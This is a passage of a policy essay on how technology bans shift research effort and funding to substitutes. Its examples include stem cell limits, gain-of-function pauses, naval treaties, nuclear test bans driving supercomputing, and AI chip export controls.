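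Much of the work that these limits and bans prevented in one place continued in another. American stem cell scientists had 3.9 times as many partners in permissive countries as in restrictive ones between 2002 and 2010, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. The United States did lose ground in creating new cell lines, which the 2001 policy targeted most directly. Scientists in permissive countries increased their efforts on new lines, so the policy moved some of that work abroad.

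Continuing under the restriction cost more, because any laboratory that used unapproved cells had to keep that work physically separate from everything that federal grants paid for. Fred Gage, a biologist at the Salk Institute, said he was limiting his effort in the field because fundraising and a second laboratory took resources "away from other things", according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. For scientists who stayed, the restriction therefore drew effort into the field from other work instead of shifting it elsewhere.

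The 2001 federal limits may even have increased the total money available. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that the policy mobilised states, industry and philanthropists who would otherwise have left the job to the NIH. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. California's $3 billion was far larger, though the state spread it over many years and several kinds of stem cell. The limits brought money into the field if they prompted even part of the state spending, but nobody knows what Washington would have spent under a more liberal policy.

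None of this evidence measures how many scientists left for other fields. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that counting citations to founding papers is a very poor way to detect moves into unconnected research. They did expect scientists to move to closely related fields. They rejected adult and animal stem cell research as their main comparison because scientists could switch to it so easily that the restriction would affect it too. If scientists did leave human embryonic stem cell research, these fields were natural places to go, and much closer to their skills than AI.

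### Induced pluripotent stem cells

The best-known claim about the 2001 limits is that they led to a better technology. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto reported returning adult mouse cells to a state much like that of embryonic cells. In November 2007 his group and Thomson's each announced the same result with human cells. The resulting cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells, can be made without an embryo.

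Supporters of the limits claimed some of the credit for iPS cells. First Things' *lead into gold moral value of embryo led to great breakthrough* (2007) argued that without Bush's policy, the ethical objection would have been ignored in the rush towards treatments and cloning. It added that Thomson had admitted to qualms about using embryos and that Yamanaka had expressed a similar concern. Fossett's *Bush and iPS cells* dismissed the claim as political spin.

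The scientists' qualms are poor evidence that the policy had an effect, since someone can dislike using embryos without any law against it. Yamanaka also worked in Japan, where American grant rules didn't apply. Vakili and colleagues class Japan among the restrictive countries, so its own rules might have encouraged him to look for an alternative, but that would not be an argument for Bush's policy.

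The limits may well have delayed the discovery. One of the researchers involved thought so, according to CBS News' *Bush And The Stem Cells*, because scientists first had to study embryonic cells to learn how to get the same result without them. Research on induced cells still depended on embryonic cells after the discovery. *Policies aimed at curtailing embyronic stem cell research would also hurt iPS* (Conger, 2011) describes a study in which scholars at Stanford, the Mayo Clinic and the University of Michigan concluded that ending federal funding for embryonic cells would seriously harm research on induced ones. In this form of technology coupling, restricting one technology also slows its replacement.

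Once induced pluripotent cells existed, they attracted money that states had raised to get around the limits. Thompson (2007), in *Can opposition to research spur innovation?*, pointed out that the crucial paragraph of California's measure established a right to research on pluripotent cells without mentioning embryonic ones, so it covered induced cells too.

President Barack Obama lifted the 2001 limits in March 2009. On 23 January 2026 the NIH (2026) stopped considering new embryonic lines for its registry and asked for advice on reducing reliance on such cells. Officials at the NIH and its parent department cited the progress of induced and adult cells as a reason. The pause is mild and gives scientists little reason to leave the field, because 503 approved lines remain eligible for federal funding (AABB, *NIH Pauses New hESC Registry Submissions, Seeks Input on Alternative Biotechnologies*,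 2026). Even FASEB (2026), a federation of biological societies that wants the pause lifted, considers the existing lines sufficient for checking the quality of new induced cells.

The NIH went further with tissue from abortions and no longer funds any research that uses it. Funding for fetal tissue work had already fallen from $115 million in 2018 to $53 million in 2024, according to HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026). A partial ban from 2019 to 2021 may have caused some of that decline, but so may better alternatives. Fierce Biotech's *NIH imposes full ban of aborted fetal tissue in research* reported that the new ban lets scientists redirect existing grants to other uses. This keeps people and money in biomedical research, at least until the grants expire.

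### Moratoria, funding pauses and security rules

Scientists themselves imposed the most famous pause in biology. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they understood the hazards better. In February 1975 participants in a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions graded by risk, and the NIH issued guidelines the following year.

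Scientists appear to have kept to the moratorium, even though no law required it. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and several of those who called for the pause were among the people best placed to break it. They could also expect it to end soon. The moratorium is a poor guide to displacement, however, because hardly anyone retrains over an eight-month delay.

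The pause on gain-of-function research lasted longer. The term covers many kinds of experiment, but the dispute concerns those that could make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding such work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked scientists with other funding to pause voluntarily. The funding pause affected about twenty projects, but the NIH soon exempted several, partly because they contributed to vaccines and disease surveillance. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after its parent department had set up a special review. In 2018 that review approved projects at two of the laboratories whose influenza experiments had started the controversy, so the pause delayed the work at those two laboratories but did not end it.

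President Donald Trump restricted the field again with an executive order on 5 May 2025. The order paused federally funded research that the government considers dangerous gain-of-function work, ended support for such research in countries such as China and Iran, and called for a new policy within 120 days. That policy came almost eleven months late, on 28 July 2026. *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), an article on the conservative news site PJ Media, quotes a statement by the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, that the policy contained the first "explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research". The policy also tightens reporting and review for other biological research, and bars high-risk work in countries without adequate oversight.

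The new rules should constrain researchers more than those of 2001 did. A stem cell scientist could comply with the earlier rules by paying for a second laboratory, whereas the 2025 order threatens violators and their employers with up to five years without federal grants for biological research. Few universities would risk that for one project. The government can also stop funding dangerous work abroad, but it cannot stop other governments from funding it. Ten weeks after the announcement, it is too early to tell whether the affected virologists have switched to other viruses, moved to other fields or are waiting.

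After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress required American laboratories that hold certain "select agents", such as anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus, to register and have their staff vetted. Dias and co-authors reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010 that the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose after 2002, more new authors entered the field, and more institutions worked together. Few critics of the rules had expected this.

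The rules arrived with a surge of funding for defence against bioterrorism, which gave researchers a strong incentive to enter the field. The study still found two signs that the rules discouraged work there. Authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen in research on a comparison bacterium outside the rules. The cost of each paper also rose two- to fivefold. Compliance probably accounts for some of that increase, but researchers may also spend money less efficiently when their funding suddenly grows. The faster departures are one of the few measured hints, in any of these cases, that restrictions move researchers to other work, though publication counts in one field cannot show where those authors went.

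The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest example of restricted work continuing in secret. The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, and then expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. An anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence in 1992, after defectors had described it to Western governments.

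The treaty provided for no inspections, and a plant that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, so the ban drove no great number of Soviet weapons scientists into other fields. It may have had the opposite effect by leaving the Soviet Union with less competition, since the United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969. (Other treaties have led governments to change weapons instead of hiding them.)

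A restriction can also come before the field exists. In December 2024, 38 scientists called in the journal *Science* for researchers not to create mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. They feared such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. They thought building one was at least a decade away, and they did not oppose research on mirror-image molecules for medicine. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell herself.

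Because so few people have worked on mirror bacteria, the proposal would displace hardly anyone now. It would mainly affect people who might have entered the field later, such as students who would otherwise have begun a doctorate on the subject. They would choose among the other available topics, with no expertise in mirror life to abandon. An early restriction therefore disrupts few careers and meets little resistance, but its effect is hard to measure because nobody knows how many people would have entered the field.

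### When bans hold

Consider anyone who might break a ban. Let *b* be what they expect to gain, *c* the cost of doing the forbidden work, *q* the chance that the authorities detect it and *f* the penalty. If they care only about the expected result, they will break the ban when

*b* > *c* + *qf*.

A ban on a technology holds completely only if no person, company or government able to build it would gain by violating the ban. If just one would gain, it can still build the technology, even if a thousand others would lose by doing so.

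Sandberg draws three conditions for success from his survey of past bans, and each affects part of this inequality. One is that the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, which raises the cost of the work and the chance of detection. Nuclear weapons meet this condition because they need rare materials and specialised plants, although Sandberg thinks political pressure has done more than law to limit their spread. By contrast, US export controls on strong encryption failed in the 1990s because copying computer code costs almost nothing and is hard to detect.

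A ban also holds better if few people want the technology. Most countries condemned or prohibited human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg attributes the success of these measures simply to low demand. In the inequality, *b* was small for almost everyone. By contrast, users of illegal drugs are willing to pay enough to support production after decades of enforcement.

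Sandberg's remaining condition is a single point of decision and enforcement, which makes both detection and punishment more certain. A 2006 American law stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, without banning online gambling itself. Some gamblers got around it, but it prevented a large market aimed at Americans from developing. The stem cell limits had no such point of control, because the federal government could withhold only its own funding, while every state, university, donor and foreign government made a separate decision.

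Biology only partly meets these conditions. A high-security laboratory is expensive and visible, but much other work needs no special buildings or rare materials. Results also spread faster than rules. Bostrom observed that the Australian mousepox findings quickly appeared in the open literature, and he doubted that anyone could contain information from open research, however dangerous it was. He had the same doubt about nanotechnology.

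The conditions under which a ban holds back a technology differ from those under which it displaces researchers. A ban may work completely and displace nobody if demand is weak, as with cloning. When demand is strong but the equipment is easy to monitor, a ban can both delay the technology and force many people to find other work. Sandberg also notes that bans affect research and commercial development more than the technologies themselves, because scientists usually work in the open for institutions that obey the law, and companies avoid legal trouble. Drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific research on the banned substances, while criminals kept improving production and inventing new drugs.

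A ban that works like drug prohibition is bad for differential development because it removes the people most likely to study the danger and publish ways of reducing it, and leaves the field to those who ignore the law.

### Three strategies and the unilateralist's curse

Yudkowsky classified strategies by how much cooperation they require. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or the member states of the United Nations. A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, so one defector can defeat it. He considered unanimous strategies unworkable, and thought majoritarian ones sometimes succeed if their supporters have decades to build a movement.

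These classes underlie his view that people can speed up a technology more easily than they can halt one. For example, it took a president to impose the stem cell limits, but a few wealthy universities and voters in a handful of states undid much of their effect on American research.

Defectors need not be malicious. Sandberg, Bostrom and the philosopher Thomas Douglas described the reason in 2016 under the name "the unilateralist's curse". Suppose that 20 groups can each release a technology that would in fact do more harm than good. Each group assesses it honestly and independently, and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is beneficial. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is

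1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

With 100 groups it exceeds 99%. In practice these figures are lower, because the groups read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes. The problem remains, since the most optimistic group decides whether to proceed, and the most optimistic of many estimates is likely to be too high.

Both arguments favour speeding up protection over trying to stop the danger. A ban has to restrain even the most optimistic group in the world, whereas one competent funder can pay for a vaccine even if all the others refuse. Sandberg's survey leads him to a similar preference, and he thinks the limits of control make the "positive" side of the strategy more deserving of study.

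But the unilateralist's curse also applies to a funder who speeds up research. Supporters of gain-of-function research defended it as protective because it might reveal which viruses to watch and which vaccines to prepare. Critics thought it was more likely to start a pandemic than to prevent one. If the critics were right, a funder who acted alone on the supporters' view would have been the unilateralist. Sandberg, Bostrom and Douglas therefore recommended that anyone in this position give weight to the judgement of others who could have acted and chose not to. The case for speeding up is strongest where a mistake would do little damage, as with a stockpile of masks that would only waste money if it proved unnecessary. It is weaker for an experiment with a more transmissible virus, which could cause the outbreak it was meant to prevent.

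## How work moves to a permitted substitute

When a rule bans one technology but leaves the goal and the budget in place, effort tends to shift to the closest legal substitute. People who obey a ban usually still want what the banned technology would have given them. For example, a navy that may not build battleships still has sea lanes to protect, along with shipyards, officers and an annual budget. It will probably spend the money on the most useful ships the rules allow.

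The permitted substitute is often in the same field, as when a shipyard switches from battleships to cruisers. Work is displaced when the nearest legal substitute belongs to another field, as when a laboratory forbidden to explode bombs buys faster computers. A restriction could speed up AI this way even if no scientist decided to change fields, because the people affected would start paying for computing.

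A substitute that grows after a ban might have grown anyway, just as researchers who change fields after a ban might have changed without it. The historical cases differ greatly on this point.

### Battleships, cruisers and carriers

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to prevent an arms race at sea. It fixed a ratio for capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of the Japanese delegation thought Japan could gain from limits on its own fleet because the Americans would have to shrink theirs. The treaty also restricted aircraft carriers but, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Cruisers only had to stay within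 10,000 tons and carry guns no larger than eight inches.

Cruisers provide the clearest evidence that the treaty changed what navies built. Most British cruisers built during the First World War displaced about half the treaty's 10,000-ton limit or less. After 1922 all five navies built cruisers close to that limit, with eight-inch guns. They are unlikely to have all chosen the same tonnage and gun size by chance, so these figures must have come from the treaty.

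The evidence on carriers is more mixed. Naval Gazing (2018) explains that the treaty allowed the United States and Britain 135,000 tons of carriers each and Japan 81,000, with a normal limit of 27,000 tons per ship. An exception let navies convert capital ships already under construction into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The Americans converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and the Japanese *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Without the treaty, these hulls would probably have become battleships or battlecruisers, and each navy might have waited years for two carriers that large.

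However, interest in carriers predated the treaty. According to the Ford Library Museum's *Early Aircraft Carriers*, the British had converted an ocean liner into a flat-topped carrier by 1918, and the Americans made their first carrier from a coaling ship. And the money saved on battleships did not pour into new carriers. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* used up 66,000 tons of the American allowance and left 69,000, according to *Carrier Evolution IV*. Naval planners considered dividing the remainder among five ships of 13,800 tons. The first of these, *Ranger*, entered service only in 1934 and proved too small. The treaty therefore affected the size of American carriers more clearly than it increased their number.

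Navies also looked for gaps in the definitions. Under the 1922 treaty, a ship of 10,000 tons or less did not count as a carrier, so Japan designed a small one, *Ryūjō*, to fit under the limit. Negotiators closed this gap in London in 1930 with a definition that covered carriers of any displacement, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. They also limited cruisers. For 15 years the limits moved work into other ships without changing what the admirals wanted. When the treaties expired at the end of 1936, Britain, the United States and Japan all started new battleships within a year.

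### Rockets and lasers

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and 288 light field guns and howitzers, and allowed it almost no heavy artillery. It did not mention rockets. About a decade later the army's ordnance office began to study them, and in 1932 it hired a young engineer, Wernher von Braun, whose team later built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. In the popular account, the army turned to rockets because the treaty had taken away its guns. Walter Dornberger, the officer who ran the rocket programme, did much to spread this explanation in his memoirs.

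Historians such as Michael Neufeld doubt that the omission of rockets from the Treaty of Versailles mattered much. The German army was already violating the treaty in secret, by developing heavy guns with the Krupp company and testing tanks in the Soviet Union, so it had little need for a legal loophole. Karl Becker, who started the rocket research, had worked on the gun that shelled Paris from about 120 kilometres away in 1918. He wanted a weapon with a longer range than any gun, and would have wanted one without the treaty. Amateur rocket societies were also flourishing in Germany at the time. The Soviet Union, which the treaty did not restrict, had its own military rocket laboratory in the 1920s.

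The timing also counts against the popular account. Hitler repudiated the limits on the army in March 1935, which left it free to build heavy guns. Yet in 1937 it opened a huge rocket centre at Peenemünde and spent far more on rockets than before. If rockets had mainly been a replacement for forbidden guns, the army should have lost interest in them. Its interest can be explained without the treaty, though the treaty could still have helped at the beginning, when the research was small and cheap. Sandberg notes that bans can set young technologies on lasting paths.

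The evidence is no better for a modern case, the 1995 protocol that bans the use of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The Red Cross praised it as the first time since 1868 that a weapon of military interest had been banned before its use in battle. Sandberg finds little interest in such weapons today, but adds that governments have developed other laser weapons that dazzle people or blind sensors, and that these "may partially circumvent the protocol".

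Dazzling lasers fall just outside the protocol's ban, but armed forces had them before it existed. British warships carried one during the Falklands War of 1982. American soldiers in Iraq later used hand-held versions to warn drivers who came too close to checkpoints, a job for which nobody would have wanted a blinding weapon. The protocol probably made dazzlers more attractive, but it wasn't the main reason for their use. They are safer in normal use because the effect wears off, but at short range a powerful dazzler can permanently injure the eye, so soldiers can still use one to cause the kind of harm the protocol forbids.

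### Nuclear tests go underground

In August 1963, amid public fear of radioactive fallout, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The agreement did not ban underground tests, and all three countries continued them. Reis (2016), a former head of the American nuclear weapons programme, recalled in a *Physics Today* article with two co-authors that the United States exploded about one warhead a week at its Nevada site at the height of the Cold War. About four-fifths of all American tests took place underground.

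The treaty's effect is easier to see by comparison with France and China, which did not sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, long after the three signatories had stopped. But the treaty was not the only cause of the move underground. The Americans had first tested a bomb in a sealed tunnel in 1957 and already knew how to get useful measurements that way, which must have made the treaty easier to accept.

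Moving tests underground made them much safer for people living downwind, although some explosions leaked. The move did very little to slow the development of new warheads. Whether the treaty succeeded therefore depends on whether it was meant to end fallout or to restrain the arms race.

### Computers in place of nuclear tests

The next restriction moved the work much further from where it had started. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed into law a nine-month moratorium on nuclear tests. His successor, Bill Clinton, extended it, and the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since. But the goal of the testing remained. The directors of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, still had to tell the president every year whether the weapons were safe and would work.

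Computers had helped to design nuclear weapons since 1945, but a test usually settled any doubt. *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, gives two reasons why fairly simple models had been good enough. Key parts of a weapon were highly symmetrical, so a one- or two-dimensional calculation represented the whole part reasonably well, and engineers replaced most weapons with newer, tested ones before they grew old. Without tests or new designs, the laboratories had to predict how old weapons would behave. Cracks and patches of corrosion are rarely symmetrical, so the laboratories needed three-dimensional models.

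Such models required far more computing power. Some two-dimensional calculations took up to 500 hours on the type of supercomputer that designers had used for some of the existing weapons. According to GAO, moving to three dimensions made a calculation 1,000 times larger, and modeling the physics better could make it another 100,000 times larger. The Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories, concluded that it needed a computer capable of 100 trillion operations a second, or 100 teraflops. Both changes together would make a calculation 100 million times larger, too large for even that machine to finish in days, so the target was presumably a compromise with what engineers could build.

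It was still extremely ambitious. Livermore's most powerful computer performed 13.7 billion operations a second, so the laboratory needed an increase of more than 7,000 times. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that takes about 19 years. The department wanted it in about ten, because the scientists who had run nuclear tests would have to check the simulations before they retired. It chose 2004 because by then more than half of the weapons would be past their design lifetimes and about half of the staff with first-hand experience of testing would have left, according to an account from the National Academies Press. Gil Weigand, who directed the computing programme, said the department wanted the 100-teraflops machine ten years earlier than the industry planned to build one (Route Fifty's *Nuke systems get $2.5b in race against time* (1998)), which agrees well with the estimate of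 19 years.

The department began the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) in 1995. Larzelere (2009) records in the official history, *Delivering Insight*, that the president asked for $45 million for its first year and Congress provided $85 million. By 2001 the annual budget was $747 million, and ASCI spent more than $5.2 billion in its first decade. In the plan that GAO examined, computers accounted for about 15% of the cost, and software and supporting technology, such as data storage and displays, for 75%. The programme also paid universities to work on simulation.

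Larzelere gives the following peak speeds for some of the main machines, as they stood in 2005.

| Machine | Installed | Laboratory | Manufacturer | Peak speed (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | 1997 | Sandia | Intel | 3.2 |
| ASCI Blue Pacific | 1999 | Livermore | IBM | 3.8 |
| ASCI White | 2000 | Livermore | IBM | 12.2 |
| ASCI Q | 2002 | Los Alamos | HP | 20.5 |
| Red Storm | 2005 | Sandia | Cray | 43.5 |
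| ASC Purple | 2005 | Livermore | IBM | 92.8 |
| BlueGene/L | 2005 | Livermore | IBM | 367.0 |

ASCI Red was the first computer to pass one teraflops, and it ran at 1.8 teraflops before an upgrade (Sandia Lab News). Purple fell slightly short of the 100 teraflops officials claimed for it, but BlueGene/L, with more than 131,000 simple processors, far exceeded that target.

### Did the test ban cause the computing boom?

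The best evidence that limits on nuclear testing shifted work to computing comes from GAO's account of the Department of Energy's budget. In early 1995 the department planned to increase its computing power 1,000-fold. That August, Clinton decided to seek a treaty that would forbid even the smallest nuclear explosion. Within a few years the department adopted plans that required a 100,000-fold increase, and officials gave the stricter rule as the reason. The department's cost estimate for 1996 to 2001 rose from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion.

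Those officials had an interest in that explanation, because a change of national policy excuses a rising bill better than a bad estimate does. GAO found that bad estimates were also to blame. For example, the department had planned to share one three-teraflops computer among the laboratories, but the secure long-distance connections were not ready, so it bought another. The two computers cost almost $220 million. Clinton's decision also cannot explain why Congress nearly doubled the first budget. Larzelere reproduces a newsletter from June 1995, two months before the decision, which reports that a House committee had already proposed an extra $40 million. That is exactly the difference between the president's request and what ASCI received.

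The moratorium of 1992 could still explain that early support, but some of the ideas were older. In 1991 Frank Bobrowicz of Los Alamos argued that computers would soon allow realistic "numerical experiments" on weapons. In late 1992 Randy Christensen of Livermore proposed a "Numerical Test Site", deliberately giving it the same initials as the Nevada Test Site. Both men were responding to a revolution in computer design. Engineers had realised they could join thousands of cheap microprocessors, of the kind used in personal computers, into one very powerful machine. Such machines would have drawn the laboratories towards simulation even if testing had continued.

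Without the ban, though, the laboratories might not have found the money, because they faced large budget cuts after the Cold War. Victor Reis, who took charge of the weapons programme in 1993, had orders to shrink it. He recalled that he first had to save the laboratories, and that the proposed test ban treaty "provided the reason for doing that". The ban gave Reis an argument that Congress accepted, but it did not automatically turn a testing budget into a computing budget, since his plan also included large experimental facilities and closer inspection of the weapons. In other cases a budget may disappear along with the activity it paid for, particularly if nobody influential has a substitute ready.

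American supercomputers would probably have improved more slowly without ASCI's money, because their makers had so few customers left. Nine companies presented ideas at an ASCI workshop in September 1994. By the following March, Larzelere writes, nearly all of them had gone out of business, were in financial trouble or earned most of their revenue from other products. The Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023) attributes the decline to lower government purchases and the rise of personal computers. Russell (2015), in *'ASCI' Turns 20; David Turek Offers IBM Retrospective*, says that ASCI and the wider programme for maintaining the weapons drove much of American supercomputing for some time. France also paid for large computers and a simulation programme after its last nuclear test in January 1996.

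Some of the results were useful far beyond weapons. The Department of Energy says it provided early funding for InfiniBand, which connects the processors in a supercomputer, and for Lustre, a widely used system for storing files. In 2008 its Roadrunner machine became the first to reach 1,000 teraflops, and the first large one to rely on accelerators, extra chips that speed up certain calculations. Companies now train many AI models on clusters of accelerators joined by InfiniBand. A limit on nuclear explosions therefore led to some of the funding for technology that AI later used. Nobody has measured how much sooner AI advanced as a result. The department's account celebrates its own programme, and buyers of video games and commercial AI services have paid for far more chips than the weapons laboratories have.

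Replacing nuclear tests with simulation avoids fallout and removes one of the main arguments for resuming tests, but it also helps to preserve the weapons. Engineers used ASCI's successor to develop the B61-12, a modernised nuclear bomb, without a nuclear test, and the programme's director expects to help with new weapons that could differ greatly from present ones. The test ban has therefore achieved less than people wanted if they supported it mainly to stop the development of new weapons.

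### Animal tests

The move away from animal testing of new drugs is a current case that involves AI more directly. In December 2022 the US Congress removed the legal requirement to test new drugs on animals before trials in people, but it did not forbid animal tests. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, went further with a roadmap for replacing animal tests, starting with those for monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made proteins that treat cancer and other diseases. The proposed replacements include computational models, such as AI that predicts whether a drug is toxic, and tests on human cells and organoids, which are tiny versions of human tissues grown in a laboratory. The FDA wants animal studies to become the exception within three to five years.

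It is too early to attribute much growth in AI to this policy, and companies already had good reasons to look for alternatives. Laboratory monkeys became scarce and expensive after China stopped exporting them in 2020. Animal tests are also unreliable, since more than 90% of drugs that appear safe and effective in animals are never approved for people. Some of the new money is staying in biology. In September 2025 the NIH committed $87 million to a centre for developing standard organoids.

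Even when companies replace animal experiments with AI, the effect on AI's wider dangers is probably small, because a program that predicts liver damage from a molecule's structure contributes little to general-purpose systems. These programs are also trained largely on data from past animal experiments, so ending those experiments quickly could slow the switch to AI, much as limits on embryonic cells threatened work on induced pluripotent stem cells.

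Replacing animal tests with computer models could help or harm patients and trial volunteers. In a London trial in 2006, six volunteers suffered organ failure after receiving an antibody that monkeys had tolerated at far higher doses. A model built on human biology might have predicted the reaction, but a model can also fail on a drug unlike any in its training data. Before relying on such a model, the FDA would need to compare its predictions with what happened to patients.

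### Chip controls

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling the most powerful AI chips to China without a licence. The rule depended on how fast a chip could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, reduced the data rate of its best chips to fit within the limit and sold them to Chinese customers as the A800 and H800. The government tightened the rule a year later to cover them.

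Chinese developers could also try to get more out of each chip. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published an unusually efficient model, V3, which it had trained on 2,048 H800s. It estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. To process each piece of text, V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The engineers also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the exchange of data, which was where the H800 was weaker than the chips sold elsewhere.

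That detail is the best evidence that the controls affected how DeepSeek's engineers worked. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also said that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Some critics concluded that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese companies to become more inventive.

Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, disagreed in January 2025, arguing that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was already falling about fourfold a year and that V3 was roughly in line with this trend. Amodei supports the controls and competes with DeepSeek, but there is independent evidence for the trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months since 2012, long before the controls. Every developer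 wants lower costs, with or without the controls. DeepSeek also built on methods that American companies had invented, such as using only part of a model at a time.

Both sides could be partly right, since a shortage can speed up an existing trend. A fair test, like the stem cell studies, would compare how quickly efficiency improved in China and in the United States before and after October 2022. But American companies seldom publish their training costs, and Washington has repeatedly changed the rules, sometimes loosening them. Smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres also make the comparison less reliable, because a company that can get around the controls has less need to use chips efficiently.

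The controls still hold a company back even if they encourage efficiency, because a company with better methods can train a still better model if it has more chips. The larger problem is that methods spread more easily than chips. DeepSeek published its model and many of its techniques, and American companies are free to copy them. A restriction meant to slow AI in one country could therefore speed it up elsewhere. Efficient models also run on cheaper equipment, which makes it harder for any government to control AI by tracking chips.

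### Predicting the substitute

In nearly all of these cases, the substitute already existed when the rule arrived. Britain had a carrier, the United States had exploded bombs in tunnels, weapons designers had been using computers for decades, and AI developers had long been cutting their costs. Someone planning a restriction can therefore learn a good deal from the side work of the people it will affect. Those people will usually prefer an option that uses their existing staff and equipment. They will also read the rule's wording closely, especially if it contains a number, so a limit of 10,000 tons leads navies to build ships of nearly 10,000 tons.

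A permitted substitute is likely to be safer if the danger came from the method rather than the goal. Nuclear tests spread fallout because the bombs exploded in the open air, so moving the tests underground removed most of it. The weapons were meant to be able to destroy a city, and they still could after testing moved underground and later to computers. Any other gain in safety is a matter of luck unless someone has paid to develop a safer option.

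The same distinction matters for restrictions on biology. If a government banned laboratory experiments that make viruses more transmissible, a scientist who wanted to know which mutations to watch for could use AI models that predict their effects. This would remove the risk of a virus escaping from those experiments. But a list of dangerous mutations from a model would be just as useful to a terrorist as one from a laboratory, and the ban would have increased demand for AI that can produce such a list.

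A rule covering the dangerous information itself would close both routes but be much harder to enforce. Naval Gazing observes that even tonnage is complicated to measure, and the negotiators in Washington had to agree on a standard. Inspectors could at least apply that standard to a ship in dock, but judging what a scientist intends to learn from a computer model would be much harder.

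## Whether researchers change fields

An institution can buy a substitute and keep its staff, as the weapons laboratories did when they replaced nuclear tests with computers. A scientist whose line of research closes has to decide whether to stay in the field and, if not, where to go.

Whether researchers change fields depends largely on how many of their skills carry over. A virologist who moves to bacteria can still grow organisms, sequence their genes and run vaccine trials, but one who moves to AI would use little beyond statistics and perhaps some programming. Equipment also discourages people from moving, since a single instrument in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000 and has no use in an AI company. Reputation carries over poorly too, because grant and paper reviewers in the new field usually don't know the newcomer.

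Scientists can also wait for a restriction to end. Suppose a scientist would lose two years of output by retraining, or half a year of output by waiting for a year and working on minor projects. If the scientist would do equally well in either field afterwards, waiting a year is better whenever the chance that the restriction ends within that year is above 25%. Virologists had good reason to wait during the gain-of-function pause that began in 2014.

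Let *V* be the value to a scientist of staying in the old field, *U* the value of working in a particular new field, and *C* the one-off loss from moving there. The scientist leaves if *U* − *C* is greater than *V* for at least one new field, and chooses the field where *U* − *C* is largest. Borjas and Doran (2015) use a similar condition in *Cognitive Mobility* to explain why mathematicians change topics.

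A ban lowers *V*, which makes people more likely to leave, but it does not directly change *U* or *C* for any other field. Suppose, in invented units, that a ban reduces the value of staying in virology from 12 to 3. Immunology has a value of 10 and a moving cost of 1, and AI has a value of 14 and a moving cost of 8. A virologist who would have stayed without the ban now moves to immunology, which is worth 9 after the cost of moving, compared with 6 for AI. The virologist would choose AI only if its value before that cost were more than 17.

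AI could still gain researchers in two ways. Higher salaries might make it more attractive, although they would also draw people from unrestricted fields. Alternatively, so many virologists might move to immunology that jobs and grants there become scarce, which would make a more distant field look better. The first to move to AI would probably be those who could do so easily, such as people who already write software to analyse genomes.

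### The price of a new topic

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to change what biomedical scientists study. He used competitions in which the NIH sets aside a few million dollars for a fairly narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. A computer program scored how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to each competition's topic, giving extra weight to rare terms. Across about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a competition, the scientist applied in roughly one in 1,800. From these choices, Myers worked out how much extra money would make up for a less familiar topic.

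Similarity had a much larger effect than money. A scientist whose work was among the closest 1% to a topic was far more likely to apply than one at the 80th percentile, and the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) puts the difference in the effect at roughly 100 times. To move a scientist by one standard deviation in similarity, a measure of how much the scores vary, the NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the required increase at $1 million a year.

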